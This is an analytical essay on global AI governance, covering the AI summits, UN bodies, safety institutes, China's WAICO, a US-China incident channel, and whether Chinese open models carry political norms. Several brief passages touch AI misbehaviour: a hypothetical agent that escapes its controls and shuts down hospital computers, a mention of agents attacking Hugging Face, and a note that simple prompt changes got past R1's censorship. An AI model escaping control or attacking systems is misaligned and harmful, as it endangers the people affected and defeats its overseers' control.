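An international body has only the powers that governments give it, usually in a treaty. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that every UN member state must apply, because each state accepted this when it joined the UN. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can enter a nuclear plant because the state has signed an agreement to let them in. Governments have not given any AI body comparable powers.

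| Body | Members | What it can do | Main output | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | Governments and companies the host invites | Issue voluntary declarations | Declarations; a scientific report | The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Advise | A yearly report | Government representatives, by design |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 member states | Hold discussions | A yearly meeting | Trump administration officials, in Geneva |
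| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Compare testing methods | Joint tests | China |
| G7 and OECD | 7 and 38 countries | Make recommendations; publish companies' reports | A code of conduct; AI principles | China, Russia |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies | Write voluntary standards | A standard for managing AI | Countries with no experts to send |
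| ITU | 194 states, plus companies | Write voluntary standards | Standards for networks and digital services | Few states, but many lack experts |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | Take decisions in a Council, once in force | None by November 2026 | All G7 countries |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Exchange views and warnings | No published agreement on testing | Everyone else |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

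Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The meeting also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on it.

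The AI summits have no charter or permanent staff. Each host draws up the guest list, chooses the theme and drafts the text, so the emphasis has shifted from one meeting to the next. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on defining when a model's risks become severe; China took part but did not sign. Sixteen companies made separate safety commitments. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

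India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, but the initiatives in it were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the subject moved from catastrophic risk towards access and economic benefit. A host who wants eighty signatures has to leave out anything that one of the eighty would refuse to sign. But the first declaration was no more binding than the last, so adding signatories did not weaken a strict rule.

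### Testers who cannot stop a release

After Bletchley, several governments set up institutes to test advanced models, beginning with Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A network of these institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members have run the same tests on the same models to find out why testers in different countries get different results. In one exercise they compared how models behaved in ten languages. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

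Membership in the network gives an institute no power over developers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their advanced models. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can neither license a model nor block its release. A June 2026 executive order encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before they release a model with advanced hacking skills. The EU's AI Office does have legal powers over models sold in Europe, but it gets them from the EU's AI Act.

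China's own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is outside the network. Its absence matters less for testing published open-weight models, since anyone with enough computers can test them. British and American officials did not need Moonshot's help to test K3 after its weights came out. They would have needed it before then, when a test might have changed Moonshot's decision to publish the weights.

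### The G7, the OECD and the standards committees

In 2023 Japan used its presidency of the G7, a group of rich democracies, to start the Hiroshima AI Process. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing for risks before and after release. The OECD, an economic organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, created a questionnaire based on the code and began publishing companies' answers in 2025. Companies that answer badly or don't answer may be somewhat embarrassed.

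The OECD adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Non-members can adopt them, as Brazil has. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, but in 2019 it accepted principles based on the OECD's at the G20, a wider group of large economies.

Standards bodies have a broader membership. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI in which each participating country's standards body has one vote. American and Chinese experts both take part. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI risks. It doesn't limit what a model may be able to do, so a company can comply with it and still release a model that helps people break into hospital computer systems. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member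 states, writes standards for networks and digital services.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has gone further and drafted a binding treaty on AI and human rights, which it opened for signature in September 2024. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it by August 2026 and none had ratified it. The treaty mainly aims to protect people from harmful uses of AI and does not limit how capable frontier models can be.

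### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN's current AI bodies began with a group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023. The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, but did not propose an agency with powers of its own. Governments accepted both ideas in September 2024, and the General Assembly settled the details in August 2025.

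The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality. Their job is to summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue is open to every UN member and first met in Geneva in July 2026. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Magliveras writes that these initiatives cannot produce binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty that would.

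The Dialogue coincided with AI for Good, a large conference that the ITU runs in Geneva. Capelouto (2026) reports in *Token diplomacy* that Trump administration officials and the leaders of the American frontier laboratories stayed away, though Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented. China sent a huge delegation. At a meeting there of the "Group of Friends of Global Governance", an alliance that China leads, dozens of Chinese officials and executives told ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere how open models could help their economies. A country can evidently use a UN meeting to gain an audience even if the UN has no power to give that country.

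### What the WAICO agreement contains

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement:

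- Asia and Russia: Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.
- Africa: Algeria, Cameroon, the Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia.
- Latin America: Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela.
- Europe: Belarus and Serbia.

No G7 country signed. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened in Shanghai the next day, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many of those represented had not joined. Thailand's prime minister spoke there, but Thailand had not signed.

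According to Magliveras, Article 2 of the agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to make people-centred AI available to all, to widen international cooperation, to narrow the gap in access between countries, and to deal with AI's risks collectively. Article 3 limits its work to civilian AI and lists its functions, which include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, coordinating "governance rules and technical standards", and encouraging open-source development.

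WAICO is to have a Council, in which every member has a seat, and a Secretariat to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council can meet only if two-thirds of the members are present, and it tries to decide by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 29 members, a meeting would need at least 20, and if only 20 attended and all voted, 14 could carry a decision. (Magliveras counts 13, but that is just under two-thirds.) With 38 members, 18 votes could be enough. China has one vote, like every other member, and Magliveras mentions no veto. Its influence would have to come from other sources, such as hosting the headquarters and having the organisation's only developers near the frontier.

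WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO may also earn money from its projects and accept contributions from companies and individuals, provided the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. An AI developer such as Alibaba could therefore, in principle, help fund a body that coordinates rules for AI.

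Magliveras suggests that WAICO might adopt binding principles and guidelines without another treaty, but he identifies no article that would let it inspect a laboratory, fine a company or override a member's laws. The firmest obligations he describes are to pay the annual contribution and to give at least a year's notice before leaving. A binding Council rule on frontier models would apply only to members, so in practice it would cover Chinese companies but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. China can already regulate its own companies, and it could leave WAICO if the other members outvoted it.

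### WAICO and the UN

Caixin Global notes that WAICO sits outside the UN system. Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* reports that in 2025 Chinese officials called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and the proposed organisation a "useful supplement". The agreement commits WAICO to promoting convergence with the UN's process. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the signing and described WAICO as a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi proposed in 2023. His presence gave WAICO some standing but did not give the UN any control over it.

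WAICO could also influence the UN. Magliveras argues that if WAICO's members agree on guidelines, the UN could hardly leave the organisation out of the Global Dialogue, or ignore its work if the scientific panel ever had to draft a legal instrument. This is diplomatically plausible, but the 38 signatories would still be about a fifth of the UN's 193 members, and the panel's present job is to summarise research.

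### WAICO since July 2026

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). A Chinese institution estimated that the 37 countries had nearly half the world's land and population, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Their combined population is about 3.3 billion, closer to two-fifths of the world's, and more than 40% of those people live in China. By November there were 38 signatories.

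A country that has signed the agreement becomes a full member only after its government ratifies it, usually with its parliament's approval. The agreement takes effect only after three countries have ratified it. On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved it in a one-sentence decision. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the 38 to do this, and describes WAICO as still preparing to become fully operational on 10 November.

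If WAICO had only three members, two would be enough for a valid Council meeting, and both would have to agree if both voted. Magliveras worries that WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement. The first members could also approve the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before most signatories had joined, so ratifying early may give a state more influence than its single vote would.

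Little is public about who will work at WAICO. After the eight new signatures, SESEC wrote that WAICO was still settling its leadership. WAICO's three listed priorities are training and other help for developing countries, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN. Drafting guidelines, which Ma had said would come first, is not among them, although the agreement still allows it.

Beijing has been more specific about its own contributions. Caixin Global reports that Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, AI application centres with groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Kazakhstan's president wants to host WAICO's Central Asian office, and Cambodia's prime minister called for wider access to advanced models and computing power. These aims depend on what Chinese companies and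 agencies provide, and a member could achieve them all without changing any rule on AI safety.

### A warning channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI risk, after Presidents Xi and Biden had discussed the subject in California. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that, according to people who attended, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and soon turned to American export controls. In Peru that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of U.S. administration.

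Interest revived in the spring of 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing, who quietly discussed an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May. China announced an AI dialogue among the visit's results. Washington had not issued a matching statement when Asia Society published its analysis.

The two governments made it a joint commitment at their summit in Washington in late September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while Beijing's text used "AI" in both places. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, though researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American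 wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The White House also promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing promised it "in November".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China AI incident channel more fully at a New York gala on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Either government would be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. Bessent also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The channel is for incidents that have already begun, whereas Eric Schmidt's no-surprise rule would apply before training.

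It is unclear whether the November session took place. Bessent spoke as if the dialogue had already begun, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due on 17 November. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

An imaginary incident shows how much remains open. If an AI agent that an American company was testing escaped its controls and shut down a hospital's computers in Chengdu, the company would first have to notice and then tell its own government. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both countries would need rules making large AI companies report serious incidents. Officials in Washington would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on,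 using a threshold both sides had accepted. Someone in Beijing would have to receive the message, understand it and have the authority to act. Finally, the Americans would have to explain enough to help the hospital without revealing how the agent got in, since the same method might be useful to an intelligence agency.

The experts VOA interviewed disagreed somewhat about which incidents should count. Triolo thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. If an incident like the agents' attack on Hugging Face reached Chinese sites but harmed nobody, officials would have to report it under Triolo's test but might not under Chan's.

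Asia Society thinks that a shortage of suitable officials may limit the talks between the United States and China as much as mistrust does. In the United States, CAISI knows the most about testing frontier models but has no authority over them. The Treasury leads the negotiations and has the president's trust, but it has a small staff and little experience with AI. In China, several ministries have a claim to AI policy, but none has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. Asia Society expects the two governments to need a year or two to build modest arrangements, probably starting with ones on cyber attacks and biological weapons. Even while they compete, both governments want to keep third parties from acquiring a weapon through a chatbot.

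### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit of Pacific economies. Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security and keep the technology under human control. China's official account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

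The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He considered this one of the trip's main achievements. The agreement would extend the understanding reached in Peru beyond nuclear weapons, but Bessent described its scope in two ways. He first referred to "any military decisions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first version, but might comply with the second if a general had ordered the battle.

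An understanding that one side describes on television is weaker than a signed text. Neither EconoTimes nor AsiaOne reports any way to verify it, and verification would be difficult because a government would have to show its rival how its weapons work. The understanding also does not cover how companies train or release models. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

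The United States therefore objects more to global rules than to talks. Within one year it voted against the UN panel, kept its officials away from Geneva and rejected global governance in New Delhi, but it also agreed to a dialogue with its main rival and expanded Pax Silica, its own group of partners. It seems willing to make arrangements it can leave or control, and much less willing to let a large group of countries set rules for its companies. China has more to gain from large groups, because most of their members have no frontier laboratories to protect and many want cheap technology.

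### Rival bodies and excluded countries

Having two sets of institutions could make AI harder to govern. If the safety institutes and WAICO developed different tests for the same danger, a company in Jakarta could choose the easier one. An incident that counted as serious in one group might go unreported in the other. Governments with only a handful of AI specialists would have to miss some meetings. A US State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that Chinese offers of partnership lead to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and "substandard Chinese technical standards". SESEC, by contrast, leaves open whether WAICO will make room for different approaches or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards.

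Defenders of a new body reply that the old ones left most countries out. Guterres made this argument in Shanghai, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The UN experts' 2024 report covered seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, the OECD principles and the G7's work. The seven G7 members took part in all of them, while 118 countries took part in none. Lesotho and Zambia signed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the OECD principles.

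Both sides have a point, though fragmentation is so far mostly a risk. WAICO has issued no standards that could conflict with anyone else's, and its membership overlaps with that of its supposed rivals. Kenya was a founding member of the network of safety institutes. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which now works through the OECD and which SESEC calls WAICO's nearest equivalent. Joining WAICO does not seem to tie a country to Chinese technology. Cameroon, an original signatory, was testing a model for its civil servants on an IBM mainframe. A Tanzanian official told Capelouto that his country was developing a national model that start-ups could build on with either Chinese or American AI. Tanzania signed the WAICO agreement three days after the article appeared.

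A voice in WAICO is less useful to these countries if the developers they worry about are based outside its member states. Zambia can now vote with China on common guidelines, but American companies have no reason to follow them unless Zambia or other members write them into law. Zambia can address the American government at the UN, provided the US attends. WAICO therefore reduces these countries' exclusion mainly with respect to China.

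### More members, few powers

The first of the three meanings of "governance follows openness" has the most support in this record, since more countries take part in discussing AI than in 2023. There is less evidence that rules have become more permissive. The bodies' declarations have softened, but they were voluntary from the start. Authority has not passed to the suppliers of open models either. WAICO gives China a platform and may later accept money from companies, but nobody has given Moonshot or Alibaba a formal say over other countries' rules.

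Even the wider membership has less to do with open models than the claim that governance follows the technology's spread implies. Britain invited China to Bletchley more than a year before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese open models famous, and governments had also agreed to set up the UN panel and dialogue before R1. Washington and Beijing resumed talks in 2026 because of Mythos, a closed American model that hardly anyone could use. WAICO fits the claim best, since Li proposed it six months after R1 came out, and Chatham House may well be right that popular Chinese models made other governments more willing to listen.

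National governments still hold the powers that matter for frontier development. The US Commerce Department switched off Fable within hours, and China's commerce ministry may soon decide which model weights Chinese companies can publish. Neither agency needs permission from an international body, and no such body could stop them.

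## How a non-Western developer or state could set norms

A government can influence other countries' rules without a vote in any international body, either because foreign legislators copy its laws or because people abroad adopt its technology and get used to how it works. Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law in China, expects open-weight models to have this effect. In a June 2026 article with Xu Lei, which Cheung and Wang quote, he argues that countries receiving powerful open models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and thinks it will last longer and persuade more people than exporting rules alone.

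This confidently restates the fourth premise, that suppliers of the technology shape the norms, but the word "naturally" does not explain how they would do so. Scholars have proposed several mechanisms for other kinds of rules, all before open-weight models became an issue.

### Campaigners, markets and equipment

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of an international norm into three stages. First, campaigners persuade a few states to adopt it, as the Swiss banker Henry Dunant, who helped found the Red Cross, did for the protection of wounded soldiers. Then other states imitate the first ones because they want to conform and to look legitimate. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. The second stage rarely begins before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and many norms never get that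 far. Only twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, but some 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote ten to twenty years before Britain and the United States, so a norm doesn't have to start with a great power. WAICO has fewer signatories than the 65 or so states that make up a third of the UN, and they have agreed only to cooperate, not to adopt a norm about how developers should behave. Finnemore and Sikkink also point out that some states matter more than others. For a norm on testing frontier models, 65 countries without a frontier developer would probably matter less than the United States and China.

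Laws can also spread through trade, without a campaign. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, calls this the Brussels Effect. Foreign companies must follow European Union rules to sell in Europe. If making a separate version for each market costs too much, they follow the European rules everywhere. They may then lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on competitors who don't export. The effect requires more than a large market, and the table applies Bradford's other conditions to China's rules on generative AI.

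| Condition | EU data protection law | China's rules on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models there |
| Regulators able to enforce the rules | Yes | Yes |
| Stricter rules than elsewhere | Yes | Yes, on political content |
| A target that cannot move abroad | Yes, European consumers | Yes, Chinese consumers |
| One version for every market is cheaper | Often | Seldom for foreign companies, sometimes for Chinese ones |

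The last condition is the main obstacle for Beijing, because a foreign company can use one model in China and another elsewhere. For example, Alibaba's chairman said in 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. But a Chinese developer may publish the same weights abroad that it uses at home, because training a second version of a very large model costs money. Chinese law would then affect foreign users through Chinese companies.

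In *The Beijing Effect* (2021), Erie and Streinz argue that China and Europe influence data rules in different ways. Chinese companies sell networks, data centres and cameras, and governments abroad want both the equipment and the control over data that Beijing has. The study included interviews between 2017 and 2020 in Pakistan, where Huawei had won an $84.7 million contract for a "safe city" system in Lahore with some 10,000 cameras. Pakistani law already favoured the state. A 2016 act let the telecoms regulator block content to protect "the glory of Islam" or national security, and an early draft of a data protection law exempted government bodies. Erie and Streinz conclude that the picture is "not one of China imposing its model". The two governments had similar aims, and Chinese equipment helped Pakistan pursue its own.

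Pakistan is the most closely studied case here, and it only partly supports Zhang. Rules did accompany the technology, but largely because the buyer already wanted them. A camera network also needs a supplier to maintain it for years, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without further contact with its maker.

### Political content in downloaded weights

A developer can influence foreign users most directly through its model's default behaviour. Chinese regulations issued in 2023 require providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion (Yaqiu Wang, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, 2026). A developer can comply by putting filters around the model, by training the model to avoid certain answers, or both. Anyone who runs the weights on their own servers gets the effects of that training but not the filters,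 which stay on the developer's servers.

According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters in DeepSeek's official app interrupt or overwrite R1's answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and R1 itself has also learned to avoid these subjects. *R1dacted* (2025) collected over 10,000 prompts that R1 censored and found that the censorship passed, imperfectly, to models distilled from R1. A simple change to the prompt got round most of the censorship.

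More recent tests show that this training targets political requests set in China and requests to organise people. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the setting, which was China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that might bring crowds together.

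Liu and colleagues could not separate the effect of Chinese law from that of training data or the developers' other choices. They could not fully separate the effect of a model's weights from that of its hosting service either, although open-weight models also refused more often when the setting was China. The difference in overall refusal rates between Chinese and American models depended on which models they compared, so comparisons within a single model are better evidence.

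Counting refusals can also miss political content. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested small open-weight models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family. Over three generations of Qwen, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the answers moved to the top of a five-point scale for repeating the Communist Party's account of events. A newer model could therefore look more open while giving more one-sided answers. The size of the shift is uncertain because a single AI model scored the answers, and on a related task human and AI judges agreed on only 54–57% of answers. In a wider screen of 46 models, only a few Chinese ones treated questions about China differently from matching questions about Western countries.

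Open weights also let users retrain a model, run it on their own computers and ignore its maker's preferences, and the maker may never find out. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. *Six misconceptions* reports that such versions refuse less often on political subjects and keep their reasoning ability. It describes the censorship as a "substantial but partly editable" part of what R1 learned. This is a serious objection to Zhang's theory, because adopting a model doesn't oblige anyone to accept its maker's preferences.

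Many users don't take that option, however. Wang cites a study by the China Media Project, a research group, of companies that offered a DeepSeek model outside China. Some tried to remove its bias, not always successfully, and others didn't try. The group also examined a local-language chatbot in Uganda, which its developers built by further training Qwen-3. The chatbot still repeated Beijing's views about China, and it also softened criticism of Uganda's own government. The softened criticism is harder to explain, since Liu and colleagues found that refusals were concentrated on China. It might come from general caution or from the Ugandan training data.

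A team building a chatbot for Ugandan farmers on a Chinese model has little reason to spend money changing its answers about Taiwan. The model's default answers therefore have the most influence where nobody checks them, so their spread is poor evidence that people accept them. It would be better evidence of a norm if Ugandans later learned of the bias and saw nothing wrong with it. Political content is also separate from safety practice. Using a model that does not discuss Tiananmen teaches people nothing about testing for dangerous abilities, though weak safeguards against hacking can pass to new versions in the same way as political bias.

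### Licences and technical standards

A developer can use a licence to set conditions on what others may do with its model's weights. The licence could, in principle, require everyone who modifies the model to test it for certain dangers. In practice, developers who want many users tend to impose few conditions. Elijah Mwangi, a Nairobi scholar sympathetic to Beijing's position, writes on allAfrica that relatively permissive licences have helped Qwen grow to more than 151,000 derivatives. In May 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi asked commercial users of its Falcon-40B model for 10% of revenue above $1 million, but it dropped the charge within days and adopted a standard permissive licence.

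Stricter licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence for Llama banned military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used Llama to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta called the use unauthorised, but suing an army research institute in China would have been futile. A licence is easier to enforce against a large company with assets in a country whose courts will uphold it.

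Technical standards are a more established route. Capelouto reports that Chinese companies helped shape UN standards on facial recognition, which many developing countries adopted. China also led the drafting of new UN rules on automated driving after a workshop in Shanghai. Non-Western experts can clearly write rules that others follow. But all the major car-making powers supported the driving rules, so Beijing could not simply have written in its own preferences and had to find wording that its competitors would accept.

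Some standards spread because they are convenient, without a committee setting them. DeepSeek's service accepts requests in the format OpenAI designed, so a customer can switch between the two with small changes to a program. DeepSeek could adopt this format without adopting any of OpenAI's policies. Likewise, developers in Nairobi could come to usually start with Chinese models without Chinese rules becoming the norm there.

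In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) warn that the spread of cheap Chinese models "risks entrenching Chinese standards". They expect this to help Chinese exporters and raise costs for American companies. The risk is plausible where a government makes a Chinese specification a condition of its contracts, but downloads alone don't entrench a standard.

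### Courses, data centres and the BRICS proposal

China also offers training and equipment. Lim and Wen (2026) report in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that Xi promised at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 to provide AI as an "international public good". In September he told the BRICS summit, a meeting of large emerging economies and their partners, that China would start a BRICS open-source AI community. According to Mwangi, China would also support joint work on large language models and run specialised seminars.

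Training officials could influence rules more than AI models do. An official who learns to regulate AI in Shanghai may go home with Chinese categories, Chinese draft texts and contacts among Chinese experts. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how professional training helped some norms and blocked others inside the World Bank. But the 5,000 training places Xi has promised over five years come to 1,000 a year, or between seven and eight for each of the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. How much the training influences rules will depend on who attends and what the courses teach.

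The United States has reduced some competing offers. According to NBR's *Codeveloping the Model*, the Trump administration cut a training programme with Singapore that had run since 2012 and a digital-policy project in the Philippines that included work on AI. It kept its main partnership with ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and some grants for training on technical standards. Wang reports that the United States has since announced a "Tech Corps" of volunteers to promote American models abroad.

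Infrastructure gives a supplier more lasting influence than a course or a free model because customers need repairs, upgrades and credit. Wang notes that Chinese companies often sell AI together with cloud services and telecoms networks. Customers can still choose different suppliers for different parts. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, but the head of the country's technology commission told Capelouto that America "leads the pack" in AI.

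Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier. The bank offered countries finance, whereas WAICO mainly offers access to models, and they observe that China has already handed over the benefits. That speeds up adoption but weakens China's bargaining position. A bank can withhold the next payment from a borrower that breaks its conditions, but China could withhold only future models, by refusing licences under its draft export controls. Doing so would give China more bargaining power, but it would also mean sharing less of its technology.

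### Votes and shared declarations

Beijing can also seek agreement on principles in organisations that include many friendly governments. The BRICS leaders declared in July 2025 that "digital sovereignty and the right to development" were central to global AI governance. Wang finds similar language about state control and equal access in several other Chinese-backed texts, which contain few commitments to free expression or access to information. An action plan with African countries goes further and records their support for China's "core interests and major concerns". None of the passages she quotes sets a test or threshold for AI models.

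Broad principles attract votes partly because they require little. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI with Chinese support, and then a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity with American support. Many countries co-sponsored both, so a vote for China's text did not show that a country sided with China. Governments can also refuse to join texts they dislike. China did not sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty or a 2024 statement on military AI, and in early 2026 both China and the United States declined to join another declaration on military AI.

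If enough UN texts describe AI as a subject for each state to control as it sees fit, a government that censors its chatbots can cite them when others object. Such texts would help China and like-minded governments resist foreign rules, but they would give China little say over other countries' domestic rules.

### Have Chinese rules followed Chinese models?

Capelouto, Yaqiu Wang, and Cheung and Wang all discuss the international spread of Chinese models, but none of them names a country that adopted Chinese AI rules because it had adopted Chinese models. Zhang's claim, as Cheung and Wang quote it, is a prediction without an example. It could still come true, since Kimi K3 is only a few months old and laws take years, but the examples so far mostly count against it.

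Cheung and Wang report that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. But the Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* describes a Singaporean policy of making its rules work with other countries' frameworks. The policy's best-known product is AI Verify, a voluntary testing toolkit. In January 2025 India's technology minister said that DeepSeek's models would run on Indian servers, which would keep users' data in the country. India later wrote its own guidelines and joined Pax Silica. Chinese laboratories had built on Meta's Llama, yet Beijing wrote its own rules for generative AI.

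Among the countries that signed the WAICO agreement, Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed AI laws in late 2025 that sort systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, and Brazil's Senate had approved a similar bill a year earlier. WAICO's signatories therefore provide more evidence of the Brussels Effect, or of simple copying of an available model law, than of "using technology to carry rules".

Similarity between countries' rules is weak evidence of whether one influenced another. China, the EU, South Korea and India all require labels on some AI-generated material, and each had its own reasons to worry about deepfakes. To show that a Chinese rule had spread along with a Chinese model, a researcher would need more specific evidence, such as copied wording, officials who named the Chinese text as their source, or a contract that made adopting the rule a condition of supplying the model.

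### Seoul, New Delhi and Abu Dhabi

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, borrows from several places. Like the EU, Korea puts extra duties on AI used in sensitive areas such as healthcare, hiring and loans. It also requires safety measures for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that American and Chinese officials have used, whereas the EU's rules for the most powerful models start at a tenth of that. The maximum Korean fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, while the EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for the worst offences. The Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Much of the act promotes the country's AI industry.

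In January 2026, Korea's science ministry dropped Naver from a state-funded competition to build a national model. Naver had used a component with weights from Qwen, and the ministry decided that its entry was not independent enough. Officials responded to a popular Chinese model by defining what counted as home-grown, which is almost the opposite of what Zhang predicts.

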